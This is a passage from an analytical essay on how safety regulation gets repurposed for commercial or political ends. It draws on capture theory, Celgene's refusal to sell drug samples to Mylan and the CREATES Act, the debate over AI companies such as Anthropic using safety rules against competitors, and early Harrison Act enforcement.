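# How safety regulation is turned to other political ends, and which design features limit it

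## What repurposing is and why safety laws are open to it

Safety regulation consists of the rules and official powers that governments use to try to protect people from harm. It includes approval requirements for new drugs, weight limits for trucks, duties on websites to take down dangerous material and, in the last few years, testing and reporting duties for companies that build powerful AI models. These rules let officials forbid an activity, delay it or attach conditions to it. Repurposing means using a rule or power justified by a safety aim to pursue some other aim, commercial or political.

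A fire inspector who closes a meeting hall because boxes block its exits is enforcing the fire code. An inspector who closes the hall because the mayor's opponents have booked it is repurposing the code, even if boxes do block the exits. Both inspectors could cite the same clause and point to the same boxes. This makes repurposing hard to prove but easy to allege, since almost anyone restricted by a safety rule can say that the real reason was something other than safety.

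Economists, lawyers and political scientists have described several problems that resemble or overlap with repurposing. The differences between them matter because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Capture and the coalitions behind safety rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers a rule or regulator toward its own interests. Writers usually cite the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) for the idea, although he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that because the state can coerce people and a firm cannot, an industry with enough political influence can get subsidies, barriers against new entrants, restrictions on substitute products and fixed prices from the state that it could not get in the market. He held that, as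 a rule, industries acquire their regulation and it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit".

That is a very strong claim, and an essay at ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, which the blog Conversable Economist sets out in *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule can do good on balance and still favor some firms over others. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, for example, and large established firms can afford it far more easily than small ones. That advantage is a side effect of the requirement, and it becomes repurposing only when somebody uses the requirement to produce it.

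Capture and repurposing also differ in that each can occur without the other. An industry that persuades its inspectors to be lenient has captured them, but they are enforcing the law less, not using it for another purpose. A president can use a safety power against a critic without any industry's support.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained why capture so often comes with a respectable cause. When Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations at the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, he expected industry to fight costly rules, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. He named his explanation after two groups that benefit from laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on principle, and bootleggers, who sell illegal liquor, profit from a day without legal competition.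 Yandle thought these coalitions do best where there is an overarching public concern to address. Writing decades later about AI licensing, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he called regulation with this double support especially durable.

The theory matters for repurposing because it traces the second aim to the coalition that first backed the law. If some of those supporters always wanted the law for another reason, nobody has to redirect it later.

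### Old rules turned to new ends

The closest term for repurposing comes from political science: conversion, which redirects an existing rule to new ends without changing its text. It is one of four kinds of gradual institutional change that Mahoney and Thelen (2010) distinguish in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. The other three are displacement, which replaces old rules with new ones; layering, which adds new rules on top of or beside old ones; and drift, which leaves a rule unchanged while the world around it changes.

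Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give an example of each process. The US minimum wage drifts because it isn't linked to inflation. It loses value as prices rise unless Congress acts, so its opponents need only prevent an update. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 was converted. Congress passed it to break up business trusts acting "in restraint of trade", but corporations persuaded federal courts that union organizing was in restraint of trade too, and used the act to hinder labor unions. Galvin and Hacker think drift is almost certainly the most common of these less visible processes, and they distinguish it from cases where officials in the field start using their discretion differently. Repurposing nearly always relies on discretion, which is the room a law leaves an official to decide when, against whom and how to act.

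Conversion is a wider idea than repurposing because it includes rules that don't concern safety and new ends that many people may welcome. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 and left weak more or less by design. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, courts read the law expansively, and the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. The process was much the same as in the Sherman Act example, so a reader who approves of this outcome but not that one is judging the ends.

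Function creep is this idea applied to databases and surveillance. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. A standard example would be police starting to search an infection-tracing register for suspects. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, and eventually the system becomes something different without anyone having argued for the change, which is part of Koops's complaint. Unlike repurposing, which requires a person with an aim, function creep can happen without anyone intending it.

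Coalitional drift is a change in how a law is used that results from a change in who controls the government. Despite the name, it has little to do with the drift of the minimum wage. MacDonald and McGrath (2019) describe the usual route in *A Race for the Regs*. The majority that passed a law loses an election, and the new majority, which may lack the votes to repeal it, uses oversight and budgets to push agencies to apply it differently. A new government that enforces an air-quality law less strictly has produced coalitional drift, but the law is still being used to regulate air quality. The government would be repurposing the law if it enforced it only against factories whose owners had backed the other party.

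Legislators know about this danger. MacDonald and McGrath studied US public laws from 1995 to 2014 and found that Congress was more likely to set deadlines for agency rules when one party held both Congress and the presidency. Agencies also finished rules faster in those periods. Lawmakers seem to want to settle the details while their allies are still in office. But the finding is about speed, and a rule finished quickly can still leave a later official a lot of discretion.

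The ordinary widening of a law differs from all of these. If a legislature decides that its drug statute should also cover medical devices, says so, debates the change and votes on it, then opponents have had a chance to object and the new aim is on the record. Even if the change is foolish, it is not repurposing, because nobody is using one aim as cover for another.

### Four questions for judging a case

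Since the accusation is so easy to make, it helps to put the same questions to every case:

1. What aim did lawmakers state when they created the power?
2. What did officials or companies use the power for?
3. Did the safety law supply the decisive authority, or could the same people have done the same thing without it?
4. What shows motive, as opposed to error or honest disagreement?

The stated aim is usually the easiest to find, in a preamble or a debate, but there may be more than one. Mahoney and Thelen describe "ambiguous compromises", in which people agree on a rule but disagree about what it is for. When a law results from such a compromise, a later use that surprises some of its supporters may be what others voted for.

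The question about authority helps reformers avoid blaming a safety law for something an official could have done without it. Suppose the mayor owned the meeting hall and could have cancelled the booking as landlord. Redesigning the fire code would then have changed nothing, because the code was only the most convenient tool.

Most cases are hard to settle because motive is hard to prove. A pretext is a stated lawful reason that is not the real reason for an official act, and people who use one rarely put the real reason in writing. Yandle, discussing a call for AI licensing by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conceded that it might be altruistic and added "who can know?" An observer can still check whether the details of a measure fit its stated aim.

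Stigler cites the United States' limits on oil imports, which were justified as national defense and by his estimate cost $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. He argued that a tariff would have been a more economical way to protect defense, because the treasury would have kept the profits from excluding foreign oil. The 1959 rules also gave the smallest refineries import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8 percent, a difference with no obvious connection to defense. Stigler's explanation was that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

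His other case concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, for the sound public reason that heavy trucks damage roads. But Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served one railroad station and 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more. The lower limit applied to trucks that competed with the railroad, even though serving a second station does no extra harm to the road.

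Stigler then compared the states and found that limits for four-wheel trucks were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where the average railroad haul was longer (trucks threatened railroads mainly on short hauls) and where more of the highways had good surfaces. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation. For six-wheel trucks, the first two still mattered, but road quality made no statistically clear difference. So the public reason did influence the limits, at least for the smaller trucks, and so did the railroads' interest. Such mixed motives are probably normal, and a test that required proof of a pure pretext would miss most of them.

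Corporations plainly had an interest in having the Sherman Act applied to strikes. The judges who agreed with them may simply have thought that a strike restrains trade, which is not an absurd reading of the statute's words alone.

### Why safety laws are exposed

Any law that leaves room for interpretation can be repurposed for other political ends. Safety laws tend to have several features that leave more room for interpretation or make repurposing harder to see and oppose.

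Urgency is one reason safety laws are open to repurposing. Legislators often write them just after a disaster, or while a technology is moving faster than they can follow, and leave unsettled questions to officials. Even with time to think, as Mahoney and Thelen note, drafters cannot foresee every situation in which others will apply their words. Franklin Roosevelt tied US Social Security to workers' contributions to fend off populists who might have expanded it recklessly. Long after those populists had gone, the same provision protected the program from conservatives who wanted to cut it. This unforeseen effect was benign, but others may not be.

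The language of safety laws also leaves them open to repurposing. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of unemployment benefits, where officials must decide what "actively seeking work" means. Safety statutes use terms that are at least as elastic, such as "harmful", "unreasonable risk" or "national security". Legislators have good reason to use such terms, because a closed list of dangers will miss new ones, but the terms also let officials apply the law to a great many things. The Harrison Act of 1914, a US narcotics law, let doctors prescribe in the course of professional practice, and the officials enforcing it decided that supplying addicted patients was not professional practice.

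Secrecy makes the four questions harder to answer. Evidence about a weapon or a software vulnerability may be too dangerous to publish, and companies guard data about their products. Sometimes the public cannot read the decision itself. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) had to rely on the AI company Anthropic's own description of a June 2026 order against two of its models, because the government had not released the text. When this information is secret, outsiders cannot compare the stated reason with the facts, which is the main way to detect a pretext.

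Finally, opposing a safety measure is politically risky. A legislator who votes against a bill called a child-protection act can expect to be attacked for it at the next election, whatever the bill contains. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors private governance over AI statutes, uses Stigler and Yandle to make a similar argument about AI. It argues that appeals to AI risk make it politically safer to back rules that would otherwise look self-interested, and that the complexity of the models forces lawmakers to depend on the industry's own experts. The reasoning is sound, but it shows only an opportunity and an incentive for capture, not that any particular AI law resulted from it. The same suspicion could apply to any safety law that a large company supports, including good ones.

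This argument is based on how safety laws are written and passed, not on a measured rate of repurposing. Non-safety laws, such as the Sherman Act, have been repurposed too.

### A worked example

When legislators delegate authority to an agency, it may choose a policy they did not want, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that punishing an agency afterwards is slow and often fails, so legislators try to constrain it in advance through the procedures it must follow.

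A numerical example shows why correction afterwards fails. Suppose policy runs from 0 (no restriction) to 100 (the strictest possible), and any new law needs the consent of two legislators. The lenient one prefers 25 and the strict one prefers 60, and each is less happy the further policy is from their preferred point. They have compromised on 45.

Now suppose a new agency head prefers 80. If she sets policy at 80, both legislators would rather have 60, which is the strict one's ideal and is 35 points from the lenient one's ideal instead of 55. They pass a law overruling the agency. They would do the same at 70, and even at 61 if passing a law has no downside for them. But if the agency sets policy at 60, the strict legislator refuses any change. The lenient one is then 35 points from her ideal, compared with 20 under the compromise, and she can't change the policy alone.

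The agency head has moved policy from 45 to 60 without any change to the law. A head who preferred 10 could have moved it to 25 instead, and the lenient legislator would have blocked any law to reverse the move. Whoever runs the agency can choose any policy between 25 and 60, so the compromise at 45 lasts only as long as that person likes it.

Suppose instead that the two legislators had written a cap of 50 into the statute. The agency head can now set a policy of at most 50. The strict legislator would like to raise the cap, but the lenient one refuses, so the veto power that used to protect the agency head's policy now keeps the cap in place. The cap works only if courts enforce it. If no court will strike down a policy of 60, the agency head sets 60 anyway, and the lenient legislator again needs a new law to reverse it, which the strict one will block.

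Elections can also undo the cap. If a legislator who prefers 70 replaces the lenient one, both would then prefer 60 to 50. They can raise the cap by an ordinary vote, though they must at least hold that vote in public.

The example also refines a point in Mahoney and Thelen, who expect conversion where officials have much discretion and defenders of the old arrangement have only weak vetoes. Both legislators here have a strong veto over new laws, but policy still changes because the lenient one has no veto over how the agency applies the existing law. Mahoney and Thelen count that veto as a separate power. Adding obstacles to legislation without adding any to enforcement makes a repurposed power harder to take back.

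A single line from lenient to strict doesn't show whom a policy is enforced against, which matters a great deal for repurposing. An official can keep policy at exactly 45 and still choose its targets. The cap at 50 doesn't prevent this, so a legislature worried about it would have to limit the targets and purposes of the power as well as its strength.

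## Companies using safety rules against competitors

Some safety rules leave a company to run the safety program for its own product, so the company, rather than officials, decides who may buy it. When a competitor asks to buy the product, the company has an obvious reason to refuse and can cite the safety rule. Generic drug makers in the United States complained for years that companies were doing this to them.

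### How a drug safety program can block a generic

A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, is a set of extra safety conditions that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can attach to a drug when a warning label is not enough. Congress gave the FDA this power in 2007. A mild REMS may consist of a leaflet for patients or a plan for informing doctors. A strict one contains "elements to assure safe use", such as certification for prescribing doctors, a register of patients or limits on who may sell the drug. About 75 programs were running in late 2014, and 39 of them had these stricter elements, according to AAFP's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, a guide for family doctors.

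Thalidomide shows why such programs exist. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness in the mid-1900s, and it caused severe birth defects. In 1998 the FDA allowed Celgene to sell it as Thalomid, for a complication of leprosy, on condition that Celgene distribute it only under strict safety protocols. Revlimid, a chemical relative that treats blood cancers, came to market in 2005 with a similar program. Both programs later became REMS, and it is hard to argue that either drug should be sold without restrictions.

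Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a generic drug maker can get approval without repeating the brand maker's clinical trials if it shows that its version is bioequivalent, which roughly means that the body absorbs the same active ingredient at the same rate and in the same amount. For that comparison, the generic maker needs a supply of the brand-name drug. *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., on new agency efforts* puts the usual requirement at 1,500 to 5,000 units. Generic makers can buy most drugs from a wholesaler, but not those that wholesalers aren't allowed to stock.

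*The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes several ways brand makers could exploit this. Some refused to sell samples and cited the REMS. Others agreed to talk and then dragged out the talks. Even a generic maker that got samples and passed its tests then generally had to negotiate again and agree with the brand maker on a single, shared safety system before it could start selling, unless the FDA waived this requirement. Some brand makers whose drugs had no REMS wrote contracts that stopped their distributors from selling to generic companies.

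Congress had foreseen at least part of this. The 2007 law prohibited brand makers from using a REMS to block or delay a generic, but it gave the FDA no way to enforce the prohibition and generic makers no right to sue over it. An early House version would have required brand makers to hand over samples, but Congress dropped that provision from the final bill.

### Mylan's requests to Celgene

The fullest account of a refusal comes from Mylan, a generic drug maker that sued Celgene in April 2014. Judge Esther Salas (2014), in *Oral Opinion*, summarized Mylan's allegations when she decided whether the case could go ahead. A judge has to assume at that stage that the allegations are true.

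Mylan began work on a generic version of Thalomid in September 2003 and found that it could not get the drug from wholesalers. In October 2004 it asked Celgene for samples through an intermediary. Celgene replied in June 2005 that it did not deal with intermediaries. Mylan then asked directly, and in December 2005 Celgene told it to get the FDA's agreement first. That took until September 2007, but Celgene did not cause all of the delay. The FDA had asked for more detailed study plans, which Mylan did not submit until May 2007. The agency then called the plans "acceptable".

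In January 2008 Celgene answered that it had concerns "independent of FDA's regulatory oversight". It asked for ten categories of information, including Mylan's history of FDA compliance and its product liability insurance. The companies took until June to sign a confidentiality agreement. They then negotiated until April 2009 over an agreement to protect Celgene from liability for Mylan's studies. Meanwhile, Celgene sent a second request for information, and in June 2009 it asked for more details about the insurance. Mylan gave up almost five years after its first letter.

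Mylan described a "nearly identical path of delay" for Revlimid. The FDA told Mylan in July 2013 that its study plans were adequate. In March 2014 Mylan asked Celgene for samples and included a signed liability agreement. Celgene responded by asking for eight more categories of information.

Most of Celgene's replies sound reasonable individually, since a company that sells thalidomide has good cause to ask how an unfamiliar buyer will store it and who pays if a pregnant woman is exposed. The sequence is suspicious because it continued after the FDA, whose program this was, had accepted Mylan's precautions and after the two companies had settled the terms on liability. Mylan also alleged that Celgene had supplied the drugs to research organizations. If so, Celgene did not think safety ruled out every sale of this kind.

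### What the courts decided

Mylan had to rely on antitrust law, which was a poor fit. An American company generally has no duty to sell to its competitors, even if it has a monopoly. There is a narrow exception, which the Supreme Court applied to the owner of several ski mountains in Aspen that had ended a profitable joint ski pass with a smaller rival. The owner's willingness to lose money in the short run suggested that it was trying to weaken the rival. Some courts have concluded that the exception covers only companies that used to do business together, which would leave a generic maker asking for its first samples with no case.

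Salas read the precedents differently, treating earlier dealings as only one possible kind of evidence about motive. The reasoning applies to drugs as readily as to ski passes. Selling a few thousand capsules at full price is profitable, so a company that refuses the sale must expect to gain something else by refusing. That might be a longer monopoly or protection from a lawsuit over birth defects, and a court would need evidence to tell which. She let Mylan's monopolization claims proceed but dismissed its claim that Celgene had conspired with its distributors.

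The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had supported Mylan on the legal question. The FTC (2014) told the court that using a restricted distribution program to hinder generic drugs could violate antitrust law, but took no position on what Celgene had done. Its commissioners voted four to one to file the brief.

No court ever ruled on that. *New Jersey District Court Issues First Written Opinion in REMS Antitrust Litigation* (Karst, 2015) describes two earlier suits over restricted drugs, one of them also against Celgene, that ended in settlements. In 2018 Salas refused to decide Mylan's case without a trial because the facts were still in dispute, according to Saiber (2018), one of the law firms that represented Mylan. Celgene agreed to pay Mylan $62 million before the trial could start. Fierce Pharma's *Wiping its slate ahead of BMS buy, Celgene to pay $117M* also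 reported a separate $55 million class action settlement. Companies settle for many reasons, so the payments do not prove that the safety concerns were a pretext.

Buyers of the drug have done worse in court. A group of health insurers argued that Celgene's refusals and several other tactics had made them overpay for Revlimid. In June 2024 Salas dismissed their complaints, finding that the alleged tactics did not support a valid claim, separately or together. Within days the drugmaker Sanofi, which Mylan was suing, submitted her ruling to the judge in that case (*Defendants’ Notice of Supplemental Authority in Support of Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The insurers' litigation was still running in May 2026, according to Law360's docket coverage (*In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation*).

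Celgene's refusal to sell samples was also only one of the obstacles to a cheaper Revlimid. Celgene held patents on the drug that ran as late as 2027. Two families of these patents covered methods of distributing a drug, and Centene's *Complaint* (2026), a new suit by another insurer, calls them the "REMS patents". A generic maker that had to copy the safety program might therefore have faced a patent on the program as well, until the last of the REMS patents expired in 2020. Because of these other obstacles, nobody can tell from the court record how much earlier a generic would have arrived if Celgene had sold Mylan samples in 2009, when Mylan began trying to get them.

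### Complaints and costs

By May 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic developers who wanted help getting samples of brand-name drugs. If a drug had a REMS, an FDA-required safety program, a developer could ask the agency to review its own safety plan and then write to the brand maker, saying that the REMS did not prevent a sale. The FDA had sent 21 of these letters, but they could not force brand makers to sell. So Commissioner Scott Gottlieb tried publicity, and on May 17 (Arnall Golden Gregory, *Say My Name, Say My Name*) the FDA published a list of the drugs and companies involved. The list covered 52 drugs, according to Endpoints News' *Who's delaying generic competition?*.

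These were complaints from interested parties, and the FDA did not investigate whether each refusal was justified. Almost 40 companies appeared on the list as sellers of brand-name drugs, and Citeline's *Industry peers among FDA access-denial list* pointed out that some were also generic makers, including Teva and Mylan. Mylan, which had spent a decade asking Celgene for samples, was itself the subject of at least one such inquiry.

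Surprisingly, many of the drugs had no REMS restricting their distribution. Gottlieb said the FDA often found this when it looked into an inquiry. The companies had limited distribution by private contract, which they could have done even if Congress had never passed the 2007 law. Judged by whether the safety law supplied the decisive authority, much of generic makers' trouble getting samples was ordinary commercial obstruction rather than repurposing of the law. Even when a drug did have a REMS, it mostly gave the brand maker an excuse, since the maker had no general duty to sell to a rival.

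The cost is uncertain too. In March 2018 the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2018) had no formal estimate to cite of what reform would save. A year later the Congressional Budget Office produced one, which appears in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples Act of 2019* (2019). The office expected the committee's bill to bring generics to market earlier and so cut the federal deficit by $3.9 billion between 2019 and 2029, with about $3.3 billion coming from lower spending and the rest from higher revenue. This forecast gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't measure what the misuse of REMS cost. It covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out most of what patients and private insurers would save, and it includes savings on drugs that had no REMS.

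### The CREATES Act

The committee approved the Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples (CREATES) Act by 51 votes to 0, and Congress enacted a version of it in December 2019. The law lets a generic drug maker sue a brand-name manufacturer for samples without bringing an antitrust claim.

*Overview*, an FDA presentation for the industry by Sharon Coleman, sets out the procedure for a generic maker to buy a brand company's drug for testing. If the drug is under a strict REMS, the generic maker first asks the FDA for a "covered product authorization". If people will take the drug in the tests, the generic maker must show that its precautions are comparable to those in the REMS. The FDA has 120 days to respond. The generic maker then sends the authorization and a request to buy to a named officer of the brand company. It can sue if, 31 days later, it has not received enough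 of the drug at or below the wholesale list price and without additional conditions. For other drugs, it can send the request without FDA authorization.

The brand maker can defend itself by showing that neither it nor its distributors had any of the drug to sell, that the generic maker could have bought the drug freely from those distributors, or that it made a proper offer in time and the generic maker failed to respond. If the brand maker loses, the court orders it to sell the drug and pay the generic maker's legal fees. If it also had no "legitimate business justification" for the delay, or disobeyed the order, the court adds a sum large enough to deter it from doing the same again. That sum can't exceed the revenue from the drug between the deadline and the delivery. If a drug earns $1 billion a year, a company that withheld a few thousand pills for a year past the deadline could owe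 up to $1 billion.

Many of these provisions correspond to a step in Mylan's dispute with Celgene. In 2008 Celgene could disregard the FDA's view of the safety plan, but that view now triggers a deadline. The ban on additional conditions rules out demands for the ten categories of information. The committee's bill also freed the brand maker from liability if the generic maker mishandled the samples, the issue on which Celgene and Mylan had spent eight months. If the FDA approves the first application, the process should take about five months.

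The CREATES Act also removes the need to prove a pretext. Mylan had to show why Celgene had refused to sell under antitrust law, but a generic maker using the act has to show only that it asked properly and did not get the drug. The court considers the brand maker's reasons when it sets the penalty, but they can't prevent the sale. This works because someone other than the two rivals can check whether the buyer's precautions are good enough.

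The available evidence mostly shows that companies use the act, not what results from it. When Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reported on the program, the FDA had issued 60 authorizations and denied only two. An authorization is permission to buy samples, so the count does not measure how many companies received them or how many generics reached patients sooner. The FDA also took down its public list of complaints once the act was in force, which makes it harder to tell whether complaints fell after 2019. According to FDA's *Access to Product Samples*, the list had served its purpose, and the law now directs complaints to the brand companies and the courts.

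The lawyer John Cox gives the brand makers' objection in *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics* (2024), arguing that the act is one-sided and its remedies so disproportionate that they are unconstitutional. If courts agreed, generic makers might keep their right to samples but lose the penalty that makes it expensive for brand makers to refuse.

### Whether AI safety rules work the same way

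The REMS problem depended on an unusual legal requirement that each generic maker test its product against a rival's. An AI developer does not have to obtain a competitor's model and prove equivalence to it before releasing its own. A large AI company that wanted to use safety rules against competitors would therefore need another method, most likely influencing the content of the rules. Researchers have begun to study this kind of influence, called regulatory capture, in AI.

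Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. They counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers get | 9 |
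| Cultural influence through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interview counts reflect the views of a small group of specialists, and a channel mentioned in 15 interviews is not necessarily twice as powerful as one mentioned in seven. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasizes some goals too heavily at the expense of others. The first two outcomes are close to the opposite of the drug case, where companies used a strict rule to protect themselves from competitors.

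*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, reports similar findings. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake, all of which are arguments for less regulation. The paper defines capture very broadly. One of its two most common categories, "elusion of law", includes violations and disputed readings of copyright and labor law, but a company that breaks a law has not necessarily influenced the people who wrote it. The paper also states that it did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

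Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a different case, in which a company's protective technology helps it escape or soften the law. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. A messaging company that cannot read its users' messages protects their privacy and also saves itself the cost of answering government demands for those messages. One of their examples of changing the law is testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies run these tests, say the science behind them is too young for binding rules, and offer voluntary commitments in the meantime.

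Yew and Judge say that such technologies may work well as protection. They argue that the technologies also serve a second function, and they base this on incentives and published statements more than on evidence of anyone's motives. If they are right, voluntary safety work can give a large company a respectable reason for something that also suits its business, as a REMS did for Celgene. But the business advantage of voluntary safety work comes from keeping regulators away, which may help competitors as much as the company itself.

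The competitors who want to use an AI safety rule may be outside the AI industry. The policy writer Dean Ball described a hypothetical case in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, during the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models. In it, a state office responsible for preventing AI catastrophes has little to do because none occur. Parents start to replace public schools with AI tutors, and teachers' unions and their allies in the legislature want something done. The tutors run on models that the office oversees, so its staff re-examine a developer's safety paperwork, decide that its assurances are not quite reasonable, and help to bring a lawsuit. Grateful legislators then give the office more power.

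Ball's story is hypothetical, and schools are only an illustration. But under the bill, the office could in fact change the amount of computing that brought a modified version of a large model under the law, and Ball saw nothing to stop it from setting a different level for each industry. One reader replied that having no office might be worse, because legislators would then respond to the first AI scandal with a broader law written in a panic.

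### The charge against Anthropic

Critics have made the charge of regulatory capture most directly against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it asks for regulation more openly than most of its rivals. In Yandle's terms, they accuse it of being both the Baptist, who supports a rule on moral grounds, and the bootlegger, who profits from it.

*Anthropic Armageddon*, a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion piece by the regulatory adviser Eric Miller, argues that three policies supported by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would disadvantage the company's competitors. The first is a federal power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller thinks this would suppress open models, which anyone can download and run, and force companies that now use them to buy access from a firm like Anthropic. The second is mandatory compliance frameworks, which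 he says Anthropic can afford and "a ten-person start-up cannot". The third is export controls on advanced chips. Miller compares the result to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic could get through it.

The comparison doesn't quite fit the REMS cases, because there brand makers exploited a program that Congress had designed and had told them not to misuse, while Miller's accusation is about the design itself. His complaint about chips is weaker evidence of capture, since he mostly argues that the controls have failed by pushing China to build its own chip industry.

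Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) defended the company's support for SB 53, a later California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. He said the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers.

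The exemption is a good answer to the point about the ten-person start-up, at least for SB 53. Compliance costs tend to favor large firms because much of the work is the same at any size. If a safety law cost every developer $5 million a year, to take an illustrative figure, that would be 0.07 percent of revenue for a company earning $7 billion, 1 percent for one earning $500 million, and far more than a ten-person company could pay. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million removes the worst of the burden, but a company just above that line would still pay 14 times as large a share of its revenue as the $7 billion company. Miller gives no figures for compliance costs, and without them it's impossible to say whether the real difference is enough to keep anyone out of the market.

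The point about customers is less convincing. Anthropic could want its customers, including start-ups that build products on Claude, to succeed without wanting the same for start-ups that train competing models. A revenue exemption also doesn't address open models. A small company might have no obligations under a safety law and still lose the free model its business was built on, if the law stopped a larger developer from releasing it.

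The industry's lobbying is evidence against the general charge that AI companies use safety rules against competitors. If safety laws protected large AI companies from competition, those companies would probably ask for them. Birhane and colleagues instead describe a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, among others, with tens of millions of dollars pledged to promote industry-friendly policies. Hundreds of chief executives signed an open letter that presented regulation and innovation as alternatives. The industry as a whole is therefore unlikely to see safety regulation as a way to protect its position. This evidence is weaker for Anthropic, which could gain from a rule that its rivals dislike.

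Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2025 it opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. But in 2024, in a passage that Yew and Judge quote, Amodei argued that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". That would be an odd argument for a company that wanted costly rules to keep competitors out. Yew and Judge see it as an attempt to steer lawmakers toward voluntary standards. So some critics take Anthropic's support for regulation as a sign of capture, while others take its resistance as one. Either group could be right about a particular bill, but the charge can't be tested if both support and opposition count as proof.

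Almost any demanding safety rule benefits large firms, whether or not somebody designed it to. The standard example is the cost of drug trials. To show that a rule was designed to benefit large firms, a critic needs to find a provision that hurts competitors and adds nothing to safety, like the Texas truck limits that depended on how many railroad stations a truck served. A company's fight against a cheaper alternative that was just as safe would also be evidence. Celgene's conduct after the FDA accepted Mylan's study plans came close to that.

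By this standard, the exemption in SB 53 is some evidence that Anthropic was not trying to shut out start-ups, since a company with that aim would be unlikely to propose sparing them. But the exemption conceded little, because few companies below the threshold could compete with Anthropic at the frontier anyway. The proposal to block models that fail safety tests is harder to judge. It would probably hurt open developers, but there is a safety argument for treating them strictly, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Much would depend on the tests. The rule would serve its stated purpose if an open model failed because it gave dangerous help that a closed model refused to give. Miller would have a much stronger case if the model failed because the test required a monitoring system that only a company selling access to its own servers could run, when other safeguards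 would have worked as well.

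## Drug rules used in moral and political disputes

Many fights over drug rules are about morals rather than money. American officials and campaigners have used drug law to fight over addiction, contraception and abortion. Much of the argument has been about what short phrases such as "professional practice" or "safe" mean, or how much evidence they require. An official who can settle the meaning of such a phrase can change policy without asking Congress.

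### The Harrison Act and "professional practice"

The Harrison Act of 1914 was formally a tax law. Anyone who sold or distributed opium or coca products had to register with the government, pay $1 a year and keep records. A seller needed the buyer's written order on an official form, but a registered doctor could dispense the drugs to a patient without one "in the course of his professional practice only". Courtwright (1992), in *A Century of American Narcotic Policy*, calls the act a complex compromise. Its main advocate, Hamilton Wright, had wanted a stricter law, drug companies had opposed him, and it was unclear whether Congress could regulate medicine.

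The compromise left open whether a doctor could supply an addicted patient indefinitely, which doctors call maintenance. The answer could affect many people, since the country had perhaps 300,000 opiate addicts at the turn of the century. Officials answered the question in different ways.

In *The Harrison Anti-Narcotic Law*, Alexander (1915), the federal prosecutor in Atlanta, told local doctors in August 1915 that the law left the dose to their honest judgment. He promised to prosecute the few who wrote prescriptions for anyone who asked, but he also wanted to relieve the suffering that enforcement was causing among the city's roughly 2,000 habitual morphine users. He relayed a proposal for the city to supply them, and thought family doctors might continue prescribing for their existing patients.

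The Treasury Department, which administered the Harrison Act, read it more narrowly. *Information on the Harrison Act* (1919) reprints Treasury Decision 2200, the department's instruction to doctors. The Treasury conceded that the act set no limit on quantity, but it wanted doctors to show good faith by reducing addicts' doses over time. Doses could rise for a patient with a chronic disease. Although Congress had not amended the act, a doctor now had to show that he was practicing medicine by trying to end the habit, and one who kept a patient comfortable on a steady dose risked losing the exemption.

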